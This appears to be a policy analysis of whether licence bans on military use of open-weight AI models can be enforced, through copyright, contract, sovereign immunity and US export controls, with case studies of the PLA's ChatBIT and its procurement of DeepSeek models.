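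The other difficulty is that copyright lets an owner control acts such as copying and distribution, but not every use of the work. In 2010 the federal appeals court for the western states considered software that played the online game World of Warcraft automatically, which the game's terms prohibited. The court ruled that breaking a licence term is infringement only if the breach involves one of the owner's exclusive rights. A ban on giving the model to an army fits that test because it restricts distribution, but a ban on asking the model to plan a raid fits less well. A developer could argue that running the model copies the weights into the computer's memory, but the game's publisher made a similar argument about its own program and lost.

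### Who has agreed to the terms?

If a copyright claim fails, the developer must rely on contract law and show that the user accepted the terms. Meta asks people to accept the Llama licence before they download the model from its official pages. American courts generally enforce these "clickwrap" agreements, even when the user has not read them.

A programmer can download many models with one command, without seeing a page of terms or clicking to accept it. In 2002 a federal appeals court in New York held that people who downloaded a free program from Netscape had not agreed to terms they could see only by scrolling past the download button. In 2014 the federal appeals court for the western states ruled similarly on terms linked at the foot of Barnes & Noble's web pages. Chae and colleagues conclude that a usage policy needs either the user's consent or enough notice to substitute for it,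 and that a policy missing from the model card gives almost no notice.

This defence is weaker for a military contractor than for a hobbyist. A large contractor's lawyers normally read a licence before the company builds a product on the model, and courts are more willing to enforce terms that people knew about. The contractor may also have records showing that it knew the terms.

Someone who receives a copy from a third party usually has no contract with the developer because, as Henderson and Lemley stress, terms of service bind only people who deal with the company. A developer can require each user to impose the same terms on the next, as DeepSeek did in its first licence, but this works only if every user in the chain complies. If one doesn't, the developer has a claim against that user but probably none against anyone further down the chain, unless it also holds copyright.

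Even a valid contract may be unenforceable, because federal copyright law overrides state law that creates similar rights. The appeals courts disagree about when this applies to contracts. The Chicago court decided in 1996 that a contract between two parties is not equivalent to copyright, because it binds only those parties, and many courts have followed it. The New York court took a stricter view in 2022, when it rejected a claim by the lyrics website Genius that Google had broken the site's terms by copying lyrics, which Genius didn't own. In 2024 a California trial judge refused to let X, formerly Twitter, use its terms to stop a company collecting public posts, partly because terms imposed on hundreds of millions of users amounted to a private copyright system.

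A military ban would probably do better than those claims, since it concerns how people use a model rather than whether they copy it. Judges may also be more willing to enforce a term that prevents harm than one that blocks competitors. But the usual examples of harm are fraud and impersonation, which most people want stopped, whereas defending the country is lawful, and a judge might not see a public interest in helping a company prevent it.

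Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators decide which uses of AI to forbid than leave it to companies' terms. California's AI Transparency Act, for example, supports a licence term by statute. A company that licenses its AI system must require the licensee to keep the feature that puts hidden labels in generated content. If the company learns that the licensee has disabled the feature, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. That duty doesn't depend on whether anyone owns the weights, but no such law supports a developer's ban on military use.

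### Does the licence travel with the file?

A licence term can't give notice to someone who never sees it. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, February 2026) audited whether models on Hugging Face include the licence text their labels refer to.

The researchers started with the 1.9 million models listed on the site in August 2025 and kept those with at least one "like", along with the models they derived from. They traced these models back to their training datasets and searched GitHub, a site for sharing software, for applications that load the models. This left 124,278 chains running from a dataset to a model to an application. In 28,724 of them, all three parts carried one of three permissive licences: MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause. The researchers then used a standard scanning tool to look for a copyright notice and the text of the licence,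 which they counted as present if at least 90% of it was there.

| Item with a permissive label | Number checked | Full licence text | Copyright notice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

Large organisations did no better. Only seven of 462 models and datasets from 15 of the best-known verified publishers on Hugging Face had both. Developers also usually dropped the notices when they used a model in software. Of 2,104 links between a properly documented model and an application, only 121 (5.75%) kept the model's copyright notice.

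Jewitt and colleagues did not examine licences with use restrictions, so these figures don't measure how often military bans are dropped. A developer that writes a custom licence may take more care to include it. Their method covers only models whose makers disclosed their training data, about 7% of the site, and could have missed some licence text in unusual places. But if publishers rarely attach the short text of the MIT licence, it would be surprising if they reliably kept long usage policies when re-uploading models. The researchers' separate 2025 audit did examine restrictive clauses and found that application makers dropped them in more than a third of cases.

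If copyright covers weights, a missing licence does not help a contractor. By default, only the owner may copy a work, and without the licence text the contractor may have no valid permission. If copyright doesn't cover weights, the missing text may leave no evidence that the contractor knew of the ban.

### Suing a government

The United States can't be sued without its consent. It has consented to copyright claims under 28 U.S.C. 1498, the U.S. Code's *Patent and copyright cases* section. If the government infringes a copyright, the owner's only remedy is to sue the United States for "reasonable and entire compensation" in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the government. The owner generally has three years to sue.

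The same rule covers a contractor, subcontractor or anyone else who infringes while acting for the government with its "authorization or consent". Under the federal purchasing rules (*27.201-1 General*), the rights holder cannot get an injunction or sue such a contractor directly. *Immunities and Defenses for Government Contractors*, a law firm's newsletter, likewise describes the contractor as shielded from infringement claims in the ordinary federal courts.

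Even if Meta owned a valid copyright in Llama and had drafted its ban perfectly as a licence condition, it couldn't get a court to make the air force delete the model. In effect, the statute turns the ban into a compulsory licence, for which the air force would pay a price set by a judge. That price is likely to be low because the model is free. KEI, a non-profit that works on intellectual property, describes the money available to copyright owners under this law as slight.

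A contractor accused of infringement has to show that the government consented to it. The purchasing rules provide a standard consent clause for patents, but a contractor accused of infringing copyright may have to show consent some other way. According to KEI, consent can be implied when the terms of a contract make the infringement inevitable. A contractor whose contract requires it to use Llama would therefore be fairly safe, but its defence would be weaker if it had chosen Llama when several other models would have worked.

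A developer that deals directly with the government can rely on a contract, but it may not be able to stop work when it thinks the government has broken a limit. Trope explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that under the ordinary purchasing rules a defence contractor must keep working while a dispute is pending. Stopping could put the contractor in breach and damage the performance record that officials consult before awarding the next contract. Commercial contracts seldom contain such a rule, so a start-up's lawyers might not expect it.

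Section 1498 does not apply to claims that arise abroad, so it offers no remedy if American troops copy the weights onto a server in Germany. Under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976, an American court can hear a case against a foreign state only if an exception applies. The most promising exception covers commercial activity connected to the United States, and courts decide whether an activity is commercial by looking at what the state did rather than why. Any company might accept a licence and download a file, so a developer could argue that a foreign ministry was acting commercially even if it wanted the model for a war. Collecting on a judgment would be harder, because the Act also protects a foreign military's property from seizure.

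The developer could instead sue the ministry in its own country. Jaeger and Geiger acknowledge in *Civil Software Licenses* that many countries protect their armed forces from lawsuits or allow only money damages.

### From developer to defence ministry

Suppose a developer in California publishes a model under a custom licence that bans military use, makes the ban a condition of the licence, and requires anyone who passes on the model to pass on the ban. A software company in Texas clicks to accept, fine-tunes the model to summarise sensor reports, and sells the result to a defence ministry without telling the developer.

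The Texas company is the developer's best target. It entered a contract by clicking to accept the licence, then broke that contract by preparing the model for military use and again by supplying it. If copyright covers the weights, the company has also infringed copyright. The developer could end the licence, seek a court order against further sales, and claim what it would have charged for a military licence. Most likely the developer's lawyers would write a letter, and the company would either pay for permission or switch to a model that doesn't ban military use.

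If an American defence contractor uses the model for the US Department of War with the department's consent, the developer's copyright claim becomes a claim for money against the government, heard in the Court of Federal Claims. But section 1498, the statute that redirects the claim, covers only infringement, so the developer could argue that its contract claim against the contractor survives. If the contractor clicked to accept the licence, the contract claim might therefore be more useful than the copyright claim.

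Fine-tuning adjusts the original weights, so the licence probably still applies to the result. If the company instead uses distillation, training a new model on the old one's answers, the new model contains none of the original weights, and the developer would have to rely on a contract term that covers outputs.

The ministry has a contract only with the Texas company, and if the ministry is American, it will have insisted on a clause allowing any lawful use. The ministry faces no claim from the developer unless the developer holds copyright in the weights. If the developer does, it could win money from the Department of War, but it could win something from Brazil's ministry only by getting past immunity in an American court or persuading a Brazilian one. The model would probably keep running in all of these cases. The developer's practical remedy is to pursue the Texas company, which may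 then be unable to deliver the next version.

Suppose an engineer at the Texas company uploads the fine-tuned model to a public site under an Apache 2.0 label, and a drone maker downloads it without having agreed to the ban or having any reason to suspect it exists. If the weights are under copyright, the drone maker is still infringing and a court could order it to stop, because the engineer couldn't grant rights the company didn't have. If the weights aren't under copyright, the developer only has a claim against the company for letting the model become public.

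### What a ban does without a lawsuit

Jaeger and Geiger argue that a ban is useful even where nobody could enforce it, because many people will respect an author's wishes without the threat of a lawsuit. They also argue that armies usually buy weapons from companies, which don't necessarily share the state's immunity, so a contractor that ignores a licence risks an expensive lawsuit. The argument about contractors is good in many countries but weaker in the United States, where section 1498 extends much of the government's protection to contractors working with its consent. The argument still applies to an American company that sells a weapon abroad or develops one at its own expense before any agency has asked for it.

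Companies' lawyers take licences seriously. Cooley, a law firm, tells clients that the licence is often the first legal question about an open-weight model, ahead of copyright and regulation. Its checklist starts with confirming that the licence allows the intended use, and includes looking into the history of any model obtained through an intermediary. Cooley sells such reviews, and its advice isn't proof that companies follow it. But a company that is about to be bought, wants insurance, or has to promise a customer that its software infringes nothing has an obvious reason to avoid a model if using it would breach a ban, even if its lawyers don't think the developer would win in court.

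Hosting companies can enforce a ban without going to court by refusing service. Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* notes that developers' contracts with the cloud companies that distribute their models often include use restrictions, although it is unclear how far those contracts change the developers' public policies. A cloud company that has signed such a contract has a reason to turn away a weapons maker and can do so the same day. Refusing service won't stop an army with its own servers, but it may stop a small drone company that has none.

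A ban also states a norm. Employees can cite it when they object to a project, and researchers and customers can see from it what a company is willing to be associated with. Jaeger and Geiger hope that if enough developers adopt their clause, autonomous weapons will become more expensive to build because less free software will be available for them.

A regulator who counts a developer's ban on military use as a safeguard may feel less need to write a rule that would bind an army. When NTIA asked in 2024 about the risks of open models, Meta cited the Llama 2 usage policy as one of its safeguards. Henderson and Lemley warn policymakers not to take such terms at face value before a court has tested them.

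Whether bans make weapons more expensive also depends on how many developers adopt them. Chae and colleagues found that 17.8% of the most popular models had a custom licence that included a usage policy, and only some of those policies mention the military. A contractor whose lawyer rejects MiniMax M3 because of its ban can download gpt-oss instead.

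## What happened when Chinese military researchers used open-weight models?

In June 2024, researchers at the main research academy of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), working with two universities, published a paper on ChatBIT, an intelligence tool they had built from one of Meta's Llama models. Meta's terms forbade military use, as the company told Reuters when asked about the paper that autumn, but it had no way to take the weights back. The PLA has since turned mainly to Chinese models such as DeepSeek, most of which it is allowed to use freely.

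### What ChatBIT was

Six people wrote the ChatBIT paper, which appeared in a journal of the PLA's National University of Defence Technology. Two worked at the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's top research body. Three were at the Beijing Institute of Technology, presumably the source of "BIT" in the name, and one was at Minzu University. Beijing's natural science foundation partly funded the work.

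Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, argued that general-purpose language models produced too much fabricated information to be trusted with open-source intelligence (intelligence drawn from public material). They collected about 100,000 dialogue records online and used them to fine-tune Meta's LLaMA-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters.

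ChatBIT was probably built on the first LLaMA, since the Chinese abstract names LLaMA-13B. Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, the Reuters report that made ChatBIT famous, called the model Llama 2 13B and dated its release to February 2023, but Meta released the first LLaMA that February and Llama 2 in July. Meta offered the first model to researchers under a separate non-commercial licence, which also excluded military purposes, and its weights leaked within weeks. Nobody has reported whether the team got its copy from Meta or from the leak.

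The researchers compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a chatbot that other developers had made from the same LLaMA model. They used BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how closely the wording of an answer matches a reference answer. ChatBIT scored 2.4 points higher on BLEU and 1.6 to 3.2 points higher on three versions of ROUGE. It also did better on sample questions. When asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT described its work accurately and Vicuna got it wrong, according to *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024), an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. This is a modest result, because Vicuna had no special military training and a model trained on a subject should beat one that wasn't.

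Pomfret and Pang made ChatBIT sound much stronger than it was by reporting that it had outperformed models about 90% as capable as GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Cheung explains that the figure comes from a 2023 claim that Vicuna reached roughly 90% of GPT-4's performance. Beating Vicuna by a few points on military questions doesn't put ChatBIT close to GPT-4.

The researchers intended ChatBIT for intelligence analysis and for answering questions on military subjects. They wrote that they would later explore strategic planning, simulation training and command decision-making. They did not say whether anyone had put it into service. Pomfret and Pang could not confirm its capabilities or computing power, and neither the defence ministry nor the researchers replied to their questions.

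Other Chinese defence researchers were using Llama at the same time. Researchers at AVIC, a state aircraft maker that the US government has designated as linked to the PLA, used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar in simulated air combat, while a separate program made the moment-to-moment adjustments. The combination scored 25 to 31% higher on the researchers' own measure of success. A research institute under Norinco, a state arms maker, worked on using the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 to control simulated troops in training exercises. Both projects named Llama 2, so Meta's usage policy clearly covered them.

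### What Meta did and could have done

Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use of its models by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". The company said it took measures to prevent misuse.

Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president of AI research at Meta, questioned whether the project had achieved much. She called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens, or fragments of text, used to train most models. That comparison is a little unfair, because fine-tuning normally takes far less data than the original training, and Meta had already trained LLaMA-13B on about a trillion tokens.

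Meta had few useful options. Ending the licence would not have stopped the researchers from using the model, and a judgment from an American court would have been very hard to enforce against Chinese state institutions. Takedown notices had already failed to contain the leak of the first LLaMA. Stricter vetting before download would have deterred only people who couldn't find a copy elsewhere.

Meta continued to publish weights after the Reuters report, although stopping would have kept later models out of the PLA's hands. It opened Llama to American defence agencies three days after the report and later published Llama 4. It withheld the weights of Muse Spark in April 2026, but nothing links that decision to ChatBIT.

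### From Llama to DeepSeek

After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Chinese military units began asking suppliers for DeepSeek by name. Most of the evidence comes from the PLA's public procurement website. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found dozens of documents from a six-month period that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. The website posts around 25,000 notices a day, so these documents are a tiny share of the total, but many of the military's purchases have nothing to do with software.

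Reuters published its own review of hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records in late October 2025. It saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. It could not verify all the tenders in the Jamestown study. In April 2026, McFaul and Bresnick of CSET, the Georgetown University centre, drew on thousands of AI-related PLA procurement documents from the previous three years in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. They gave examples of requests for language models but no count.

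In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation into Chinese AI models. The investigation mostly concerned American companies that use these models, but the committees also examined PLA purchasing records. The table combines their examples, as reported in IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), with those from CSET.

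| Date | Models named | What the PLA asked for | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | Models to run on a military office network and adapt locally | IANS |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek "and other large models" | A cyber range, where staff practise attacking and defending computer systems | McFaul and Bresnick |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek-70B, Qwen-32B | Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for modelling electromagnetic and infrared signatures | McFaul and Bresnick |
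| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, document drafting, flight-path analysis and image comparison | McFaul and Bresnick |
| January 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen | Servers for a command information system | IANS |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi, MiniMax | Software development and AI agents on a network with no internet access | IANS |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Help with medical records and clinical decisions | IANS |
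| July 2026 | DeepSeek | A cyber range | IANS |

Much of this is office work that any large organisation might want to automate. The cyber ranges are more worrying. Both notices include requests for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", so they may describe the same project. Other documents CSET reviewed include requests for DeepSeek to help command groups of unmanned vehicles and to support "psychological attack" and propaganda systems.

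The May 2025 request for "DeepSeek-70B" probably concerned an American model. R1 itself has 671 billion parameters, and the 70-billion-parameter version that DeepSeek published alongside it is Meta's Llama 3.3, trained further on R1's answers. If the laboratory wanted that version, it was buying chips to run Llama under a Chinese name, and Meta's ban applied. Counting the notices that name DeepSeek may therefore exaggerate how far the PLA has moved away from American weights.

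### What a procurement notice proves

A procurement notice is good evidence that a unit wanted a particular system on a given date. It is often better evidence than an official's speech, because the unit must describe its needs precisely enough for companies to bid. But the unit may have cancelled the purchase, or bought the system and never used it. The House committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. McFaul and Bresnick accept that their documents can't support comprehensive claims about the PLA's adoption of AI.

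The counts could also be too low. Secret purchases presumably don't appear on a public website, and a unit can download an open-weight model such as Qwen without creating a procurement record.

An award notice is stronger evidence than a request because it names a company that won the work. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024, and identified 1,560 winning organisations. These figures show how many suppliers the PLA can call on, but they don't measure the spread of DeepSeek because the period ended just before R1 came out. Cheung and Lau found that private companies, rather than state-owned ones, had won most of the contracts to build DeepSeek into PLA tools. One of the largest contracts went to Shanxi 100 Trust, which sells computers based mainly on Huawei chips.

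Suppliers' own statements call for more caution because, as Haver (2025) warned in *Artificial Eyes*, a study by the security company Recorded Future, people who build or sell these tools have an incentive to exaggerate. Haver searched PLA newspapers, academic papers, patent applications, procurement records and contractors' publicity. One Chinese defence contractor said it had provided the PLA with an intelligence model based on DeepSeek, and Haver concluded from this that the PLA was "likely" using DeepSeek for intelligence.

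Patents and papers mostly record ambitions and experiments. Beihang University, known for military aviation research, filed a patent for using DeepSeek to help drone swarms deal with small, slow, low-flying targets, though Reuters noted that a patent doesn't necessarily describe working technology. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University wrote that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, which would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not check this claim, and even if the figure is right, it doesn't measure the quality of the assessments.

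Some PLA researchers share these doubts. Cheung and Lau describe studies, including work from a PLA artillery and air defence academy, that found DeepSeek's V3 model sometimes gave unstable or risky tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Evaluators at defence research institutes complained that tests were small and that they couldn't reproduce results when networks were under stress. The PLA is quite interested in open-weight models and has some pilot projects, but there is no publicly documented case of the models giving it a battlefield advantage.

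### How much did publishing the weights help the PLA?

Cheung reads the Llama papers as evidence that American technology is improving China's defences, and wants more oversight of open models. The strongest support for this view is that the ChatBIT team began with a working language model, so it needed only a specialised dataset and a modest amount of computing. In a commentary, RSIS (2025), a Singapore research school, similarly treated ChatBIT as a reason for governments to watch military uses of open models more closely.

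William Hannas, CSET's lead analyst, told Reuters that he saw no way to keep China "out of the cookie jar", because Chinese and American scientists collaborate too much. Meta's reply to the report also suggests that restrictions would have little effect, since it said one outdated model hardly mattered compared with China's own spending and models.

The argument about Chinese alternatives was weaker in 2024 than it is now. Alibaba had published its first Qwen models in 2023, under terms that didn't mention the military, so the ChatBIT team could probably have built something similar on Qwen. DeepSeek had published models too, though its licence then banned military use. But the LLaMA weights came out months before either company's models and may have been the best available to a team that started early. Publishing them probably saved some PLA researchers time but gave them nothing they couldn't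 soon have got from Chinese developers.

Since then, the Chinese alternatives have become very good. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes Qwen as widely used by developers worldwide. The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee, which have reason to stress the dangers of Chinese AI, reported that the United States lacks an open-weight alternative competitive on price and performance. They also reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release months earlier. A PLA cyber unit looking for an open-weight model in late 2026 has no obvious need for an American one.

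The House committees believe that much of this Chinese progress rests on capabilities taken from American models through distillation. If so, keeping weights secret protects less than it seems to. Reuters' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had used the outputs of closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train their own systems. One PLA unit wanted help with sensitive source code but considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. It used OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 to summarise code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries for use inside military networks.

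That unit's workaround also shows why weights matter. An army won't send its secrets to a foreign company's server, so a hosted model can help it only indirectly, while a downloaded one can work on the secret material itself. American weights therefore had a military value that American hosted services lacked. Their value to the PLA fell sharply once Chinese developers published comparable ones. It could rise again if an American developer released a model well ahead of the Chinese ones, and Meta's defence that the model was old would not apply in that case.

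### What became of the bans

The ChatBIT breach came to light because the researchers published their work, naming Meta's model in the abstract and their institutions under the title. Reuters and Cheung reported it about five months later, and it is unclear how long the work had been going on before that. There is no sign that Meta knew until Reuters called. A unit that fine-tuned Llama and published nothing about it would very likely never have been noticed.

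The breach led to no reported penalty for the researchers. Its effects were in Washington, where it gave Representative McCaul an argument for export controls and Meta a reason to show that Llama served American forces too. AVIC and Norinco were already under American restrictions, so they had even less to fear from a licence. Cheung's description of such terms as "paper tigers" is accurate for the PLA.

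The PLA needs no permission to use DeepSeek's current models, because DeepSeek moved to the MIT licence, and most of Qwen is available on similar terms. MiniMax is the exception, because the licences for its M2.5, M2.7 and M3 models ban support for "any military purpose". In its project of May 2026, the PLA nonetheless named MiniMax's models among those it wanted on an internal network. It might have meant the older M1, which MiniMax released under Apache 2.0, or MiniMax might be willing to grant an exemption, as Meta did for the United States. If neither is true, MiniMax is in an odder position than Meta was, because it can point to a published request but would be accusing its own country's army.

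## How do export controls treat published weights?

An American developer can generally post its weights on a public website without an export licence, even if it would need one to send the same file privately to a foreign arms maker. This is because US export law generally does not control technology and software already made public, a rule known as the published exclusion. In January 2025 the Commerce Department created the first US export control aimed at weights, which exempted published ones. The department never enforced the control and formally withdrew it in November 2026. The exclusion does not cover a contractor's private military version of a public model, or the help an American company gives a foreign army in using one.

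### When weights count as published

Two departments license most US exports with military uses. The State Department licenses weapons and related technical information under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses most other goods, software and technology under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Items that the State Department alone controls fall outside the EAR, according to BIS's text of the regulations.

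Under the published exclusion in section 734.7 of the EAR (eCFR, *§ 734.7 Published*), unclassified technology or software is not subject to the regulations once it has been "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The examples include public libraries, open conferences and "posting on the Internet on sites available to the public". The exclusion also covers a manuscript, dataset or algorithm that its author sends to a journal or conference, intending it to become public.

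If a developer in California wants to give its weights to a foreign arms maker on the Entity List, Commerce's list of foreign organisations that generally need a licence to receive American goods, it needs a licence to email them, which Commerce would very likely refuse. The developer can instead post the weights on Hugging Face for everyone without asking permission. The EAR then no longer apply to the file, and the arms maker can download it.

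The exclusion for published material makes sense for a physics paper, since there is little point in licensing each reader of something anyone can read, and few people want scientists to need a permit to publish. It is harder to justify for weights, because whoever downloads them gets a working system as well as knowledge. But the exclusion also covers published software, which people have been able to download and run for decades.

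Commerce has twice narrowed the exclusion for published material where publication concerned it. Published encryption software remains controlled unless its source code meets certain conditions. Published files that can be fed directly into a machine, such as a 3D printer, to make a gun also remain controlled. Commerce could add a similar provision for model weights but has not done so.

A developer's own licence can affect whether its weights count as published. Apache 2.0 and MIT let anyone pass the file to anyone, so they raise no difficulty. For other licences the answer is less clear. The law firm WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) says many open-weight models would escape control "depending on the terms of their license". Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) lets anyone redistribute the model if they include a copy of the agreement and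 display "Built with Llama". These terms restrict how people pass the model on but not who may receive it. Under the usage policy, however, users also promise not to let others use Llama for military purposes.

Llama probably still counts as published, since Meta offered it to the public and the ban is on use. A developer whose licence prohibited giving the model to any armed force would have a weaker case that its weights are published, because that term restricts dissemination. Yet a ban on distribution is the kind of military ban most likely to be enforceable under copyright law. A developer that drafts its ban with a copyright suit in mind may therefore make its weights easier for Commerce to regulate.

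### The control on closed weights

In the last week of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule concerned advanced chips, but it also put the weights of the most powerful closed models on the control list, in a new category, 4E091. Exporting those weights to any country would require a licence, with an exception for companies based in the United States and 18 partners, including Britain, France and Japan. BIS worried that thieves could copy weights and immediately send them anywhere in the world.

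The threshold was 10^26 operations, the individual calculations a computer performs during training. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token, so a model with a trillion parameters, all active, would cross the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens:

6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 10^26

Any later fine-tuning counted towards the total, according to WilmerHale.

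BIS exempted published weights, citing its general practice and a 2024 NTIA report that advised against restricting open models for the time being. It also exempted closed models trained with less computing than the most advanced published model. If someone had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would have become exempt. This makes some sense, since controlling a closed model achieves little when a stronger one is free to download. But it also meant that Meta or DeepSeek could have loosened the controls on everyone else's closed models by publishing a large enough model.

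According to the National Law Review, the Diffusion Rule controlled a closed model built by further training a published one only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was higher. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes about 4 × 10^20 operations, some 60,000 times below that limit. Almost any military fine-tune of a public model would therefore have fallen outside the rule, though it might still have needed a licence under ITAR.

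The rule could also apply to weights that a foreign company produced abroad in a data centre running on controlled American chips. It did not restrict the use of hosted models through apps or APIs, because BIS wanted people abroad to benefit from advanced models while the weights stayed in secure places.

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, and Commerce under secretary Jeffery Kessler told officials not to enforce it, as the law firm Akin reported in *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that Commerce had only stopped enforcing the rule, though news reports had often treated it as ended. The control on closed weights was still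 in the regulations.

Commerce sent a replacement for the Diffusion Rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The department later removed the original rule through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November.

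### Rules and proposals in late 2026

The November rule restricts computing power, not weights. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, wherever it is, that will supply significant computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. They also need one to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient belongs to an American company. BIS thinks chips sent to those five countries are especially likely to end up with someone else. Data centres that already served companies from the embargoed countries or Macau have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts online retailers' and social networks' recommendation systems.

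An army that relies on open weights still needs chips to run them. The Chinese military laboratory that asked in May 2025 for a DeepSeek model and sixteen Nvidia H100 chips could download the model freely, but an American exporter needed a licence to send the chips. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can reduce the risks of open weights only at the right chokepoints. Computing power is the obvious chokepoint, but a small model can run on a laptop, whose export governments are unlikely to control.

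On 12 June 2026, Commerce told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers. Commerce lifted the restriction nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards, according to *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), a commentary for Foreign Policy In Focus. It is far from clear that letting someone use a hosted model counts as an export, since the weights stay on the developer's server. Anthropic could still obey the order because it controlled access to the models. If Commerce had given Meta the same order about Muse Glimmer, Meta could not have switched off the copies people had already downloaded, and the EAR would not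 have applied to them.

In May 2024 Representative McCaul introduced the ENFORCE Act, which would have given Commerce clearer powers to control exports of AI systems that threaten national security. Congress did not pass it before its term ended. McCaul later cited ChatBIT as a reason for export controls.

The 2026 proposals mostly concern Chinese open models entering the United States. One would make companies liable for hosting such models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said sanctions are "on the table", according to Lawfare. Some officials also suggested export controls in retaliation for Chinese developers' alleged distillation of American models, Tech Policy Press reported. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter opposing broad limits on open models. Export controls restrict what leaves a country, so they are an odd way to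 deal with Chinese weights that Americans can already download. Hosting liability would have more effect because it would apply to American companies with business at risk.

### What the exclusion leaves out

A fine-tuned model that its owner keeps private is not published, even if its starting weights were public. If a contractor adapts gpt-oss for an air force and delivers it on a disk, the exclusion for published weights covers OpenAI's original file but not the contractor's version. The restrictions on that version depend on its purpose and what went into it.

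A general assistant, fine-tuned on public manuals to draft letters and answer questions about procedure, would probably fall under the Commerce Department's rules. Since no entry on the control list names AI weights any more, it would usually need a licence only for embargoed countries, listed organisations and certain forbidden uses. ITAR is much stricter. It covers the weapons and military equipment on the US Munitions List, software directly related to them, and technical data, such as the information needed to design, repair or operate them. A model that helps a particular missile choose its flight path is very likely to count as directly related software. A model trained on a fighter jet's repair manuals is a harder case. The weights contain no readable manual, but a user may be able to get much of the manuals' content by asking. A careful exporter would treat the weights as technical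 data if the model can reproduce that content.

ITAR also excludes public information, but more narrowly than the Commerce Department's rules do. Unlimited public release qualifies only if the responsible government agency has approved it first. A contractor therefore cannot avoid ITAR by posting its missile model's weights on Hugging Face without that approval, and doing so could itself be an illegal export.

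Helping a foreign army can also require permission, even if the help draws only on public information. Under ITAR, training foreign forces or helping foreigners design, modify, operate or use a weapon or other military item is a "defence service", and the State Department must approve the agreement to provide it. An engineer who shows a foreign artillery unit how to connect freely downloaded Llama weights to its fire-control computer is probably providing such a service. Separately, the EAR forbid Americans to support military-intelligence organisations in China, Russia and some other countries without a licence, whether or not any controlled item is involved.

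### An ally asks for a copy

Suppose a contractor in Virginia downloads Muse Glimmer, which Meta released under Apache 2.0, and fine-tunes it privately for the US Navy. After a demonstration, Japan's defence ministry asks for a copy. How export controls treat the transfer depends on what the contractor would provide.

| What the contractor provides | Published? | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The unchanged Muse Glimmer weights | Yes | Outside the EAR, no licence needed |
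| A private version fine-tuned on public manuals for office work | No | Under the EAR, probably no licence needed for Japan |
| A private version fine-tuned on controlled radar data | No | Under ITAR, State Department licence needed |
| Engineers who help Japan build the public model into a missile system | The weights are, the help is not | Defence service, State Department must approve the agreement |

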